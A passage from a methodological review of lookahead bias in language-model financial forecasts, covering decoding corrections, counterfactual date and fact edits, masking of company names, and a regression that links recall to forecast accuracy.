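Even perfectly deleting a list of outcomes from a model wouldn't recover the forecast it would have made without training on later text, because the model also learned general lessons and shifts in word meanings from that text. Zhang and Stadie point out that a fact that must be excluded for one forecast date is legitimate evidence for a later one. A test with questions from fifty different months might therefore need fifty models, each with different facts removed.

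### Correcting the forecast as the model writes it

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, leave the large model alone and adjust the scores from which it computes the probability of each next token. They train two small models, one on text to be forgotten, such as news from after 2010, and one on text to be kept. The difference between the small models serves as an estimate of what the later text contributed:

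corrected score = large model's score + α × (score from the "keep" model − score from the "forget" model)

The number α sets the strength of the correction. Here is how it could work for the Kodak question, with invented scores:

| | Score for "up" | Score for "down" | Probability of "up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 5 | 1 | 98% |
| "Forget" model | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| "Keep" model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
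| Corrected, α = 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 73% |
| Corrected, α = 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 38% |

The forecast changes from "probably up" to "probably down" depending on α. In one general test of unlearning, the researchers chose the α that brought the results closest to those of a model retrained without the unwanted text. They could do this because such a model existed, but there is none for a large commercial model. *Divergence Decoding* (2026), a fuller account of the method, describes the retrained model as the gold standard but usually too expensive to make.

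The method recovers the earlier model's forecast exactly if later text changes the scores of large and small models in proportion. Researchers could test that assumption on models small enough to retrain. The assumption might fail where a large model has learned something from later text that a small one can't learn.

Merchant and Levy also tested the method on company mergers. They selected 41 deals that Google's Gemma 3 27B could recall and a smaller version mostly couldn't, then asked the larger model which companies a given buyer might consider in the following year. After the correction, the model named the actual target significantly less often. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed with this form of correction, from 77.9% to 77.6%.

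So the method can suppress chosen facts without much damage. But the experiment doesn't show how many merger targets a model with no later knowledge would have named. It would have named a few, because some mergers are predictable. The other financial test, on airline shares, removed reports from 2014 to 2016 and kept those from 2022 to 2024, so it tested the removal of old information rather than knowledge of the future.

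Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, do without the small models. Their method, FinCAD, runs the same model twice, once with the financial data for a trading decision and once with a prompt designed to bring out its memory of what happened. It then subtracts some of the second set of scores from the first:

corrected score = (1 + α) × score with the data − α × score from memory

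It sets α separately for each company and date, and makes it larger when the model is unusually confident about that date. For Qwen2.5 14B, the correction cut simulated trading returns on five famous shares by an average of 45% for 2010 to 2020, but hardly changed them for 2025, which is after the model's cutoff. This would be expected if the correction mostly removed memory, although it could also have lowered returns by making good decisions worse.

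The researchers then ranked eleven models by their simulated trading results for 2010 to 2020 and compared this with their ranking for 2025. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.78 without correction and 0.85 with FinCAD. When the researchers instead gave the models a more strongly worded instruction not to use later information, the correlation was 0.48. Eleven models and one year of later data are too little to establish how large these differences are, but the instruction didn't make the historical ranking a better predictor of the 2025 ranking.

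Li, Wang and Ma acknowledge that FinCAD removes only part of the bias and that there is no true counterfactual to check it against. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests unlearning methods, notes that corrections made during generation may hide knowledge without removing it. Hiding it would be enough for a forecast if the result matched what the earlier model would have said. Both corrections also need the model's token scores, so an evaluator who sees only the answers can't apply either directly.

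## Changing the date or the facts

An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can still run a *counterfactual test*. This means changing something in the prompt that should affect reasoning but not recall, or recall but not reasoning, and comparing the new answer with the old one. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to eleven tasks outside forecasting. They changed the tasks' usual rules and found that language models, including GPT-4, did consistently worse on the changed versions, though they didn't fail completely.

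Suppose a researcher gives a model the US growth, inflation and interest rates of November 2008 and asks where the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, will set its rate a year later. The outcome is famous, because the Fed cut the rate almost to zero that December and kept it there for seven years. The researcher can replace the figures with those of a booming economy but keep the date, or keep the figures and change the date to 2030. With invented forecasts, the results might look like this:

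| Prompt | Model that reasons from the figures | Model that recites the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Real figures, dated 2008 | 0.5% | 0% |
| Boom figures, dated 2008 | 3% | 0% |
| Real figures, dated 2030 | 0.5% | 2% |

The boom changes the reasoning model's answer, but the date does not. The reciting model's answer doesn't depend on the boom, but the model has no memorized outcome for 2031, so it must produce its answer some other way.

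These tests don't produce the counterfactual forecast, because they change the question and not the training. Zhang and Stadie measure the accuracy that leaked text adds by comparing the model with a "twin" retrained without that text:

E[(twin's forecast − outcome)² − (actual forecast − outcome)²]

Without the twin, a counterfactual test can give evidence that memory affects an answer, but it can't measure how much of a model's score comes from memory.

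### The same economy in 2030

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, changed the date in economic forecasts. One of their prompts gives an interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%, the US figures for spring 2005. It tells the model to use no other knowledge from after May 15, 2002, and asks for the Fed's rate a year ahead. One version gives today's date as May 15, 2005, and the other gives it as February 15, 2030 and shifts the dates attached to the figures to match.

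In one answer to the 2005 version, the Chinese model Kimi-K2 forecast 5.0%, which was the actual rate a year later. Its explanation cited the Fed's behavior in the 1990s and added a quarter of a point for each of eight meetings. The argument is sensible, but the model could also have remembered the 5.0% and found an argument to fit. Comparing answers for the two dates is a way to look for such recall without relying on the explanation.

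The comparison needs two assumptions:

- *Clean cutoff*: the model uses only the figures in the prompt and what it knows from before the instructed cutoff.
- *Date neutrality*: if the cutoff is clean, the same figures produce the same distribution of forecasts for any two dates at least three years after the cutoff.

If both hold, then

distribution of forecasts dated 2005 = distribution of forecasts dated 2030

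If the distributions differ, at least one assumption is false. Anyone who attributes the difference to the cutoff must therefore show or assume that the date alone has no effect. Both assumptions may still be false even if the distributions match.

Eliseev and Seleznev tested Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, three models with public weights. Each model forecast the interest rate, inflation and growth one year ahead, using figures from 80 quarterly dates between May 2005 and February 2025. The researchers collected 100 forecasts for each version of each prompt. They compared the two versions' forecasts with a permutation test, measuring the largest gap between the cumulative distributions and then shuffling the date labels 10,000 times to see how often chance produced a gap at least that large.

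With the cutoff three years before the true date, the tests rejected the hypothesis of equal forecast distributions for all nine combinations of model and variable. The p-values were at most 0.00008 after a strict correction for testing 80 dates. This shows only that the forecasts differ on at least one date for each combination. The differences were especially noticeable around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

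For November 2008, the prompt gave growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. All three models forecast lower values for all three variables when the prompt gave the true date than when it gave 2030. Eliseev and Seleznev read samples of twenty answers to find out why. Given the true date, the models usually treated the figures as the start of a recession, but given 2030, their answers expressed more concern about inflation. Kimi-K2 often mentioned rate cuts and financial stress that occurred after its instructed cutoff of November 2005. DeepSeek often predicted a recession without mentioning any real event.

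These answers are good evidence that at least Kimi-K2 broke the instruction. They are weaker evidence that the models used the outcome, because a forecaster in November 2008 would also have known about the financial crisis. A model that ignored the 2005 cutoff but used nothing from after November 2008 would fail this test even though it had no lookahead bias. Eliseev and Seleznev acknowledge that a model might mistake the forecast date for the cutoff.

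### When the model may know the background

They therefore ran another test in which the cutoff is the true forecast date. The 2005 prompt and its 2030 version now both allow knowledge up to May 15, 2005, so a model can no longer fail by confusing the two dates.

But removing the three-year gap introduces another possible explanation for a difference. Training gives a model a lot of information about the economy of 2005 that isn't in the prompt, such as what officials were saying about interest rates, but no such information about 2030. Eliseev and Seleznev call the resulting distortion *context bias*. It can make a backtest a poor guide to later performance even though it doesn't involve knowledge of the future, since a model may have less information about next year's economy than about the economy of 2005.

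The table shows how often the two sets of forecasts differed at the 5% level. The last column is a baseline calculated from Eliseev and Seleznev's check of date neutrality. They set the cutoff to August 2025, close to the models' release, so the models would have little or no later knowledge to leak. Then they compared forecasts dated February 2030 with forecasts dated in each of 41 other quarters from 2025 to 2035.

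| Model and forecast | True date compared with 2030 | Other dates from 2025 to 2035 compared with 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2, interest rate | 83% | 8% |
| Kimi-K2, inflation | 80% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2, growth | 85% | 20% |
| Qwen3, interest rate | 86% | 16% |
| Qwen3, inflation | 89% | 33% |
| Qwen3, growth | 94% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, interest rate | 85% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, inflation | 94% | 28% |
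| DeepSeek-V3.1, growth | 86% | 40% |

If the date made no difference, the last column would show about 5% or less. The models' forecasts evidently change with the date even when there is hardly any future information to leak. The baseline is rough, because it uses only five sets of economic figures and compares every other date with the same 2030 forecasts. Still, it suggests that a general sensitivity to dates doesn't explain most of Kimi-K2's differences. Qwen3's growth forecasts are much less convincing, since they differed for two out of three pairs of dates in the baseline.

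These percentages count small and large differences alike. Eliseev and Seleznev also compared the sizes of the differences in ten cases where date neutrality looked worst. In most of them, moving between future dates changed the forecasts less than moving from the true date to 2030. The two moves had effects of similar size on Qwen3's inflation and growth forecasts from February 2025 figures. Some of Qwen3's growth forecasts also depended on the month. Large differences remained when each true date was compared with the same month of 2030 to remove this effect.

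Matching forecasts can also be uninformative. On eight dates in 2009, 2020 and early 2021, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 gave practically the same interest rate forecasts whichever date they were given. The Fed's rate was already at zero and the economy was weak, so presumably nearly all the forecasts were zero. A model would have given that answer whether it remembered the outcome or reasoned from the figures.

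Individual answers show both context bias and lookahead bias. Given figures from May 2021, Kimi-K2 forecast growth of 6.0% in one answer with the true date and 1.2% in another dated 2030. The 2021 answer cited government stimulus and the vaccination campaign, which economists knew about at the time, so context could explain the whole difference.

Qwen3's inflation forecast from August 2008 is a clearer case of using later knowledge, because it cited the collapse in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. Even with that knowledge, the forecast was badly wrong. It predicted inflation of 2.1% for the following July, but prices fell by about 2% over the year to that July.

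Eliseev and Seleznev suggest that if a model passed the test with the three-year gap, researchers could score its 2030-dated forecasts instead of the ordinary ones. None of the three models passed. When given figures from before May 2020, the models almost never mentioned Covid or a pandemic in their 2030-dated answers, except to say that they couldn't use that knowledge. This makes those answers look less influenced by hindsight than the ordinary ones, but the models could still have used such knowledge without mentioning it.

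### Editing a company's accounts

A researcher can also keep the date and change the facts, which should change the answer if the model is forecasting from them. For example, the researcher could take a company's financial statements, turn a rise in profit into a fall, and ask whether earnings will grow next year. If the model still answers "yes", it may be recalling what happened to the company.

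If a model's forecast stays the same after the accounts are edited, that doesn't show whether the model remembered the outcome or failed to understand the numbers. *Caution Ahead* (2025), a paper on AI in accounting and finance, finds that language models are extremely poor at numerical reasoning and that commercial ones have significant lookahead bias, so either explanation is possible.

Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, found a similar problem in fact-checking. When they altered numbers in claims and evidence, sometimes so that the correct verdict flipped, the accuracy of even leading models fell by up to 62%. A researcher who edits financial accounts should therefore first ask the model whether profit rose or fell in the edited version. If the model gets this wrong, its forecast is not evidence of recall.

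Another control is to invent the whole case, so the model has no outcome to remember. Khaybullina (2026), in *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, wrote artificial earnings announcements and separately reversed the share's recent price movement, the tone of some uninformative commentary, and whether earnings beat expectations. Six small models each answered 2,016 prompts. Khaybullina measured how far each reversal moved the model's relative score for its possible answers.

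Reversing the earnings surprise moved the score by 86.80 percentage points in one model and by −0.19 points in another. In five of the six models, the empty commentary had a larger effect than the earnings. The models' accuracy in reading the numbers, measured in a separate check, ranged from 51.0% to 95.8%.

A model can thus ignore important evidence even when it has nothing to recall, so a test that uses edited accounts needs a baseline from cases without a memorized outcome. The largest of the six models had only about 7.6 billion parameters, and leading models may behave differently.

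### Editing the inputs to a trading backtest

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) edited the information given to five trading agents, which are programs that use a language model to decide what to buy and sell. All five ran on GPT-4o. For each of ten large US companies, they chose 30 important moments between January 2022 and June 2023, before the model's cutoff. They altered or removed news, replaced prices with averages or random movements, and changed financial indicators.

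The agents' predictions stayed the same in 69% to 82% of cases. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly reciting memorized patterns. That would follow only if the edits should have changed most predictions, and their examples vary in this respect:

- For Nvidia in May 2022, they replaced revenue of $8.29 billion, up 46% on the year, with a disappointing $7.64 billion, and made the company's outlook gloomier. This is a clear reversal of the news, though the price data stayed the same.
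- For Apple in January 2023, they turned a 4.2% gain in the technology sector into a 2.8% loss but left the company's own data alone. An analyst could reasonably have kept the same forecast.
- For Tesla in October 2022, they turned a five-day price rise into a fall. But they also changed an indicator of price momentum from −18.26 to −0.93, which made it much less negative. These edits point in different directions.

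An agent's habits can also produce matching answers. Suppose an agent ignores its inputs and memory and answers at random, choosing "hold" 80% of the time and "buy" and "sell" 10% each. Two of its answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 66%, which is close to the lowest figure in the study.

Random variation matters for the answers that did change, too, so the effect of an edit is

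share of answers that change after the edit − share that change when the same prompt is repeated

Li and colleagues report only how often answers stayed the same after an edit. Without the repeated prompts, it is unclear how many of the 18% to 31% of answers that changed would have changed anyway. The agents could therefore be even less sensitive to their inputs than the study suggests.

The most useful control for memory would be to make similar edits to events after GPT-4o's cutoff. If the predictions stayed the same as often as they did for earlier events, recall couldn't be the main reason. Li and colleagues found that the agents' trading returns were 50% to 72% lower in 2024 than in 2021, but they didn't compare sensitivity to edits before and after the cutoff. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) used this kind of split for a related test that removes companies' names.

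Li and colleagues also built a system, FactFin, in which the model writes a trading program instead of making each decision itself. The programs' decisions stayed the same in only 24% to 34% of edited cases. However, the researchers had selected programs partly because their decisions changed after edits, so a low figure is expected. A program with no forecasting skill, such as one that buys or sells according to the last digit of a share price, would also respond to many edits.

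Models can also respond strongly to the wrong evidence. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu (2026) found that adding one AI-written article pushed 56% of three small models' forecasts across the 50% line, and that adding five articles worsened their Brier score from 0.18 to 0.37. Lu also added neutral articles as a control, which separates the effect of an article's content from the effect of having more text. A counterfactual test should therefore include a prediction of which way an answer will move. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) scores the direction and size of each change in a forecast after new evidence.

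### The assumption behind each conclusion

Each result of a counterfactual test has a natural interpretation that needs at least one further assumption:

| Result | Natural interpretation | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| New date, different answer | The model used later knowledge | Neither the date itself nor background known at the time explains the difference |
| New date, same answer | The model did not use later knowledge | Later knowledge would have affected the two answers differently |
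| New facts, same answer | The model recited the outcome | The model understood and accepted the edit, and the edit should have changed the answer |
| New facts, different answer | The model reasoned from the evidence | The change is in the right direction, exceeds random variation, and doesn't depend on later knowledge |

Researchers can't easily tell whether a model treats an edited fact as true. For example, a prompt dated November 2008 that describes a booming economy contradicts much of what informed people knew at the time. A careful forecaster might suspect a mistake and rely on that background knowledge instead. A model might likewise give the edit little weight, even if it used no information from after November 2008. Its answer would then barely change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it was repeating a memorized outcome.

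An altered case may also be harder just because it is unfamiliar. Psychologists have had a similar dispute over analogy puzzles built on the alphabet. Critics of an earlier study pointed to models' results on puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet, which were less likely to resemble the training text. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied with evidence that models can solve these puzzles too. Failing an altered task is therefore weak evidence of recitation unless it is about as hard as the original for someone who has memorized neither.

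Leaked knowledge can also affect both versions of a prompt. A model might recognize the unusual combination of a 1% interest rate, 0.8% growth and 3.7% inflation as late 2008, even in a prompt dated 2030. It could then forecast a rate near zero for both dates and look like a good reasoner, which would ignore the date. Eliseev and Seleznev raise this possibility themselves.

The model may not even need to recognize the year if it has learned a general lesson from later events, for example that rates can stay low for years after a financial crisis. It could apply that lesson to the original figures, give the same forecast when they are dated 2030, and change its forecast sensibly when they are altered to show a boom. It would then pass both kinds of test without giving the counterfactual forecast.

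## Hiding names and dates

*Masking* means replacing the names, dates and numbers in a text so that the model can't tell which case the text describes. Unlike changing a date or editing accounts, masking adds nothing false to the prompt. It is supposed to leave only the evidence, for example that orders rose at some company while costs fell.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues show how masking can fail, using an earnings call by Ethan Allen, a US furniture maker. They had a language model replace the names, places, dates, products and numbers in the chief executive's opening statement with placeholders such as "number_a". They told the model that not even an expert should be able to recognize the company or its industry. When they then asked GPT-4o for the company, quarter and year, it correctly answered Ethan Allen, first quarter of 2018.

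The masked statement still described a business with wholesale orders, a retail division and design centers. It also mentioned production delays caused by political events in an unspecified place, and said that a change in the tax laws had helped earnings. Someone who follows the furniture business might recognize the company from these details, and the tax change suggests early 2018, because Congress cut US corporate taxes in December 2017. GPT-4o's correct answer therefore doesn't show that it had memorized this call.

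### When a mask is valid

Let M(Q) be the masked version of a task Q. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call a mask valid if it meets two conditions:

- *Future-invariance*: A(M(Q), θₜ) = A(M(Q), θ). A model trained only on earlier text would give the same answer to the masked task.
- *Detectable skill*: on masked cases from before its cutoff, the model is more accurate than a baseline such as guessing.

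If a model shows no detectable skill on masked text, it may be bad at forecasting, or the mask may have removed information it needed. For example, a headline about weak demand for some product in some region is hard to use. A headline saying that a smartphone maker faced weak demand in China in late 2018 would be more useful, but it would also point to Apple.

Even a valid mask may not recover the original forecast. For that, the masked answer must also match what the earlier model would have said about the unmasked text:

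A(M(Q), θ) = A(Q, θₜ)

This can easily fail. A model trained up to early 2018 could have used the identities of the speakers on the Ethan Allen call and what it had learned about the company's past, but in the masked task the company is anonymous. Doing well on that task shows skill at it, which may be enough for testing whether models can interpret business news, but doesn't establish what the earlier model would have forecast for Ethan Allen. Conversely, someone who could establish the equation above could recover the earlier model's forecast without detecting any skill, since that forecast may itself have been bad.

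If a model identifies the company, it can connect the text to the outcome, which is a good reason to distrust the mask. Lopez-Lira and colleagues go further and say that future-invariance has failed. That is too strong, because their definition compares only answers, and a model trained up to early 2018 might have given the same answer.

### How often models identify the company

The table shows how often GPT-4o named the right company from masked texts written before its cutoff.

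| Masked text | Correct company |
|---|---|
| Earnings calls by Apple, Meta and Microsoft | 100% |
| Earnings calls by large companies | 65.8% |
| Earnings calls by medium-sized companies | 40.8% |
| Earnings calls by small companies | 30.9% |
| Single headlines about the largest tenth of companies | 7.5% (1.4% by chance) |

The result for single headlines is less impressive than it looks, because always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0% of the time.

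GPT-4o was usually worse at identifying dates. It got both the quarter and the year right for 93% of Apple's calls, but for only 2% of Meta's and 1% of Microsoft's. It therefore had little chance of connecting a Microsoft call to that quarter's outcome, though it could still have predicted "up" more often because it had memorized the long-run rise in Microsoft's shares.

Texts from after the cutoff help to show how much of a model's ability to identify a masked company comes from memory of the case and how much from ordinary inference about the business. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a month of masked headlines about a company, it named the company 21.1% of the time for headlines from before its cutoff and 28.6% of the time for later ones. The later sample had only 133 groups of headlines, and the mix of companies may have differed, but these results don't suggest that the model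 needed to have read the headlines before.

In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found something similar with earnings calls. Their main sample dates from after the October 2023 cutoff of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. After a standard program replaced names, dates and numbers with placeholders, GPT-4o-mini still named 66.9% of the companies. It presumably worked most of them out from what it knew about their businesses, or from clues the program missed.

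For single headlines, accuracy for the largest companies hardly changed, from 7.5% before the cutoff to 6.9% after it. Chance accuracy rose from 1.4% to 7.1% because the later sample had 14 companies instead of 71. Lopez-Lira and colleagues see a sign of recall because accuracy was well above chance before the cutoff and no better than chance after it, but this difference comes mostly from the rise in chance accuracy.

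Recovering hidden dates seems to depend more on memory, since it requires knowing when events happened. The same researchers gave GPT-4o front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal* with the dates removed but the names left in. For headlines from before its cutoff, it got the year right 98.5% of the time and the exact day 47.0% of the time. For later headlines, these figures fell to 28.8% and 7.9%.

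Inferring the company and date behind a text can be just as harmful as recalling them. Once a model works out that a text comes from Ethan Allen in early 2018, it can use anything it remembers about the company's later results, even if it has never seen the text before.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also tried removing the original wording. They had GPT-4o turn each headline into a general statement about its economic effect, then masked that statement. "Amazon Launches Kindle in Mexico" became a sentence about a firm that might earn more by reaching new consumers. GPT-4o named the right company for 46.3% of Apple's headlines but only 0.6% of Nvidia's. A model that often guesses "Apple" would get many of Apple's headlines right even if they revealed little, so the 46.3% is weak evidence that the mask failed.

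The researchers' claim that GPT-4o identified industries far more often than chance holds only for consumer companies, where it was right 62.4% of the time, against 20% by chance. Its accuracy was near or below chance for the other four groups. Across all five groups, it was right about 25% of the time, while always answering "other" would have been right 52% of the time.

They also count the share price forecasts from these sentences as detectable skill, because accuracy exceeded 50% for all seven companies tested. But accuracy for Microsoft was 50.7% over about 1,300 days, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

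### The case for masking

More thorough masking works much better. In *Entity Neutering* (2025), Joseph Engelberg, Asaf Manela, William Mullins and Luka Vulicevic have a language model mask and paraphrase a text repeatedly until an independent model can't name the company. After they did this to more than 500,000 financial news articles, ChatGPT and other models identified the companies no more often than chance. For articles whose company remained unidentified, the masked and original versions received the same sentiment rating more than 90% of the time and predicted share returns about equally well.

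Lopez-Lira and colleagues adapted the masking prompt from this work, but their published prompts don't include the repeated testing and paraphrasing, so their identification rates may overstate how often thorough masking fails. When Wu and colleagues used the repeated procedure on earnings calls, the identification rate fell from 66.9% to 9.0%.

However, Wu and colleagues also found that masking removes useful information. In their example, an announcement of 10,000 layoffs suggests deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but may suggest careful cost control at a profitable technology company. After masking, the two announcements can look identical.

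To measure the loss, they had GPT-4o-mini read 2,488 calls from after its cutoff and estimate the chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit within a year. When the model read the original calls, a one-standard-deviation increase in its estimate went with a 6.1-point higher probability of a downgrade. With masked calls, the figure was 4.7 or 4.9 points, depending on the method. Recalled outcomes are unlikely to explain the difference, because the downgrades came after the cutoff.

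The masked and original estimates had a correlation of about 0.91, so two sets of ratings can agree closely and still differ in how well they predict. Leaving in only the numbers and dates, or only the names of people and organizations, raised the figure to 5.8 points, but these details are also among the most likely to identify a company.

### What the difference measures

ABFER's *Discussion*, a set of conference slides about Gao and colleagues' work, suggests comparing each forecast with its masked version as a direct test for memory. The results above show why the difference is hard to interpret. It combines at least three effects:

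unmasked accuracy − masked accuracy = benefit of later knowledge blocked + benefit of legitimate information lost − harm from distraction avoided

*Distraction* here means that general knowledge about a company interferes with the model's reading of the text.

Mullins and his co-authors treat the difference in predictive power between the original and masked text as an upper bound on lookahead bias. Wu and colleagues object that the difference can also reflect information lost in masking. In that case the true bias would be smaller than the difference, so the bound would still hold but be looser. The bound fails if masking helps the model more by removing distractions than it hurts by removing information. It also fails if the model can still use later knowledge despite the masking, because that knowledge improves predictions from both versions and cancels out of the difference.

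Wu and colleagues found little sign of lookahead bias in their data, because the estimates predicted downgrades no better before the cutoff than after it. This evidence is limited because the earlier period covered only the year before the cutoff, which models often recall less well, and because the results are too imprecise to rule out a link between estimates and downgrades that was a third stronger before the cutoff.

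### Better results without the name

Masking can improve a forecast. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) had GPT-3.5 judge whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's share price. They then simulated buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news. In the masked version, they replaced the names of the company and its best-known products with "Blahblahblah". The table gives the average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

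| Headlines | With names | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters, before the cutoff | 10.74 | 13.84 |
| Thomson Reuters, after the cutoff | 6.07 | 12.23 |
| Collected from the web, before the cutoff | 25.08 | 30.97 |
| Collected from the web, after the cutoff | 16.32 | 11.09 |

Masking helped in three of the four comparisons, but only the Thomson Reuters difference before the cutoff is statistically significant (p = 0.017). The average returns in that comparison differ by 3.10 basis points. The paper's text gives 4.37, which is the difference between the standard deviations.

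Glasserman and Lin attribute the improvement to distraction. In one of their examples, a headline said that the drug company Pfizer would buy its competitor Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 classified this as bad news for Allergan's shares when the headline included Allergan's name, and as good news when the name was masked. The shares rose by 6%. The deal collapsed six months later, and they suggest that information about the collapse in the model's training data may have affected its answer to the unmasked headline.

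If so, the distraction was a form of lookahead bias. Glasserman and Lin use that term only for knowledge of what happened right after the headline, which should improve the simulated returns. But knowledge of later events can also make a forecast worse, and they suspect most of the distraction before the cutoff came from such knowledge. The better results with masked headlines therefore don't show that later knowledge had little effect on the model.

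They also suggest that the model was overconfident when it knew the name. On the web headlines, the average loss was 242 basis points when the answer with the name was wrong and the masked answer was neutral, and 97 when the masked answer was wrong and the answer with the name was neutral. But the second case was twelve times as common, so the difference in average loss can't explain the overall advantage of masking.

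The results after the cutoff could in principle separate the effects, because the model then has no later knowledge for the mask to block. If the other two effects stayed the same over time, subtracting the difference after the cutoff from the difference before it would leave the benefit of later knowledge. This gives about +3 basis points for the Thomson Reuters headlines and −11 for the web headlines. With only 15 months of data after the cutoff, it isn't clear whether later knowledge helped or hurt.

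The mask also removed fairly little. In a headline about Microsoft, it hid the company's name and "Xbox" but left in the game title *Halo Infinite*, which many people could connect to Microsoft.

### When the model can't name the company

If a model can't name the company in a masked text, that doesn't prove the masking works. A different prompt might get the model to name it, and the model can also use its memory of later events without knowing which company the text describes. Suppose a masked company statement from January 2020 reports strong bookings for sea voyages and mentions an outbreak of disease abroad. A model might guess the wrong cruise company and still forecast a collapse, because it remembers that the pandemic stopped nearly all cruises. The masking would pass the identification test even though the forecast relied on memory.

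Even when names and dates are hidden, an industry, a period or a general economic mood can be enough for a model to draw on what it memorized. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) masks company names and target prices in analysts' reports but keeps other financial forecasts, valuation ratios and the written explanations. These details are useful evidence, but they could also suggest when the report was written and what kind of company it covers.

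Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, masked much more. Their trading agents saw only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them for 300 Chinese shares, with made-up labels in place of names and dates. Ten leading models tried to identify 200 cases. The best one included the right share among its five guesses in 10.2% of cases, and no model got both the share and the approximate date right in more than 1.5%.

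The researchers say this certifies the mask. But five random guesses among 300 shares would succeed only about 1.7% of the time, so the best model did roughly six times better than chance. An agent might also benefit from recognizing only the period. The Chinese market rose by 24.3% between early September and mid-November 2024, so a model that recognized those weeks would have had good reason to buy almost any share.

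Their experiments also show that names can affect a model's decisions without improving them. Given real names, one model described a share as a "defensive blue-chip" and recommended buying more, although the data it was given contained nothing about the company's business. With the names masked, it made no trades in any of the 25 comparable cases. Yet in the main version of the task, its median return was −2.11% with real names and dates and −1.83% without them.

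In the longer masked test, nine of the ten models picked shares worse than a neutral benchmark after the researchers accounted for market movements and investment style, and the tenth was close to neutral. The models may lack skill at choosing shares, or prices alone may give them too little information. This ambiguity arises when a masked test detects no skill.

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, found a small signal in masked data on large US companies. To check that it was genuine, they randomly reassigned their system's scores among the companies. The average strength of the link between scores and returns fell from 0.015 to 0.0004, and they conclude that the original scores reflected legitimate patterns. But shuffling would also remove the predictive power of scores based on memorized returns. The test shows that the scores contained information about returns,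 but not whether it came from the masked data or from memory.

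## Measuring whether recall drives the forecast

A model can memorize an outcome without using it in a forecast, so Gao and colleagues ask whether a model's forecasts are better in the cases where it remembers more. If they are, memory may be the reason, but if they are equally good either way, there is little sign that memory helps.

### Asking for the memory separately

Gao and colleagues put two questions to Llama 3.3 70B about each of 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. One showed the headline and asked whether the news was good, bad or neutral for the company's share price, which they scored as +1, −1 or 0. The other was the recall probe they used for Kodak, which asked about the next trading day without showing the headline. From the token probabilities for its answer, they calculate the *Lookahead Propensity*, or LAP:

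LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A LAP near 1 means the model picks a direction, and a LAP near 0 means it answers "unknown". Kodak's LAP was about 0.9999, and the average was 0.41. None of the 7,806 queries for 2024, which is after the model's cutoff, produced a LAP above 0.0001. This is strong evidence that LAP depends on the model's training data.

However, LAP counts wrong answers as well as right ones. To see whether the answers were right, the researchers compared P(up) − P(down) with actual returns. In the half of the sample with higher LAP, an increase of 1 in this difference was associated with a return 0.306 percentage points higher (t = 3.59). The link is real but weak. The share price moved by more than 2.6% on about a fifth of the days, so the link would have been much stronger if the model had correctly remembered the direction. On most days with a high LAP, the model probably had only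 a vague or mistaken idea of what had happened.

Even the Kodak case doesn't show that memory drove a forecast. The headline in the prompt was "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients", and the model called it good news. It could have done so because of the word "Triples", without recalling anything about the next day.

### The regression

To compare many cases at once, Gao and colleagues fit this equation:

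next-day return = φ × forecast + η × LAP + δ × (forecast × LAP) + company and date effects + error

The company and date effects absorb differences in average returns between companies and between days. The other terms work as follows:

| Coefficient | Estimate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.141 | Extra return, in percentage points, for each step up in the forecast when LAP is 0 |
| η | 0.024 | Extra return when LAP is 1 instead of 0 and the forecast is neutral |
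| δ | 0.162 | How much the effect of one forecast step grows when LAP goes from 0 to 1 |

Leaving aside the company and date effects, the equation predicts these returns:

| Forecast | LAP = 0 | LAP = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (+1) | 0.141 | 0.141 + 0.024 + 0.162 = 0.327 |
| Neutral (0) | 0 | 0.024 |
| Bad (−1) | −0.141 | −0.141 + 0.024 − 0.162 = −0.279 |

The gap between good and bad news is 0.282 points when the model recalls nothing and 0.606 points when it is sure it recalls the day. The increase comes entirely from δ, the interaction between forecast and recall, which is statistically significant (t = 3.64). The estimate of η is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

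An increase in recall of one standard deviation of LAP (0.415) adds 0.162 × 0.415 = 0.067 points to the effect of a forecast step. That is about 32% of the 0.21-point effect estimated without LAP in the equation. Average LAP is almost equal to its standard deviation, so recall would account for roughly a third of the forecast's average effect if the whole interaction came from memory and a LAP of 0 meant no memory at all. Gao and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, because they designed the test to detect contamination, not to measure it.

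They also had the model read 106,994 earnings calls from 2006 to 2020 and predict each company's capital spending two quarters later. One standard deviation more recall strengthened the forecast's effect by about 12%. This result is much less secure, because its t-statistic is 2.01, just above the usual threshold for significance. LAP was also below 0.2 in 96% of cases, so the estimate depends on a small number of remembered quarters.

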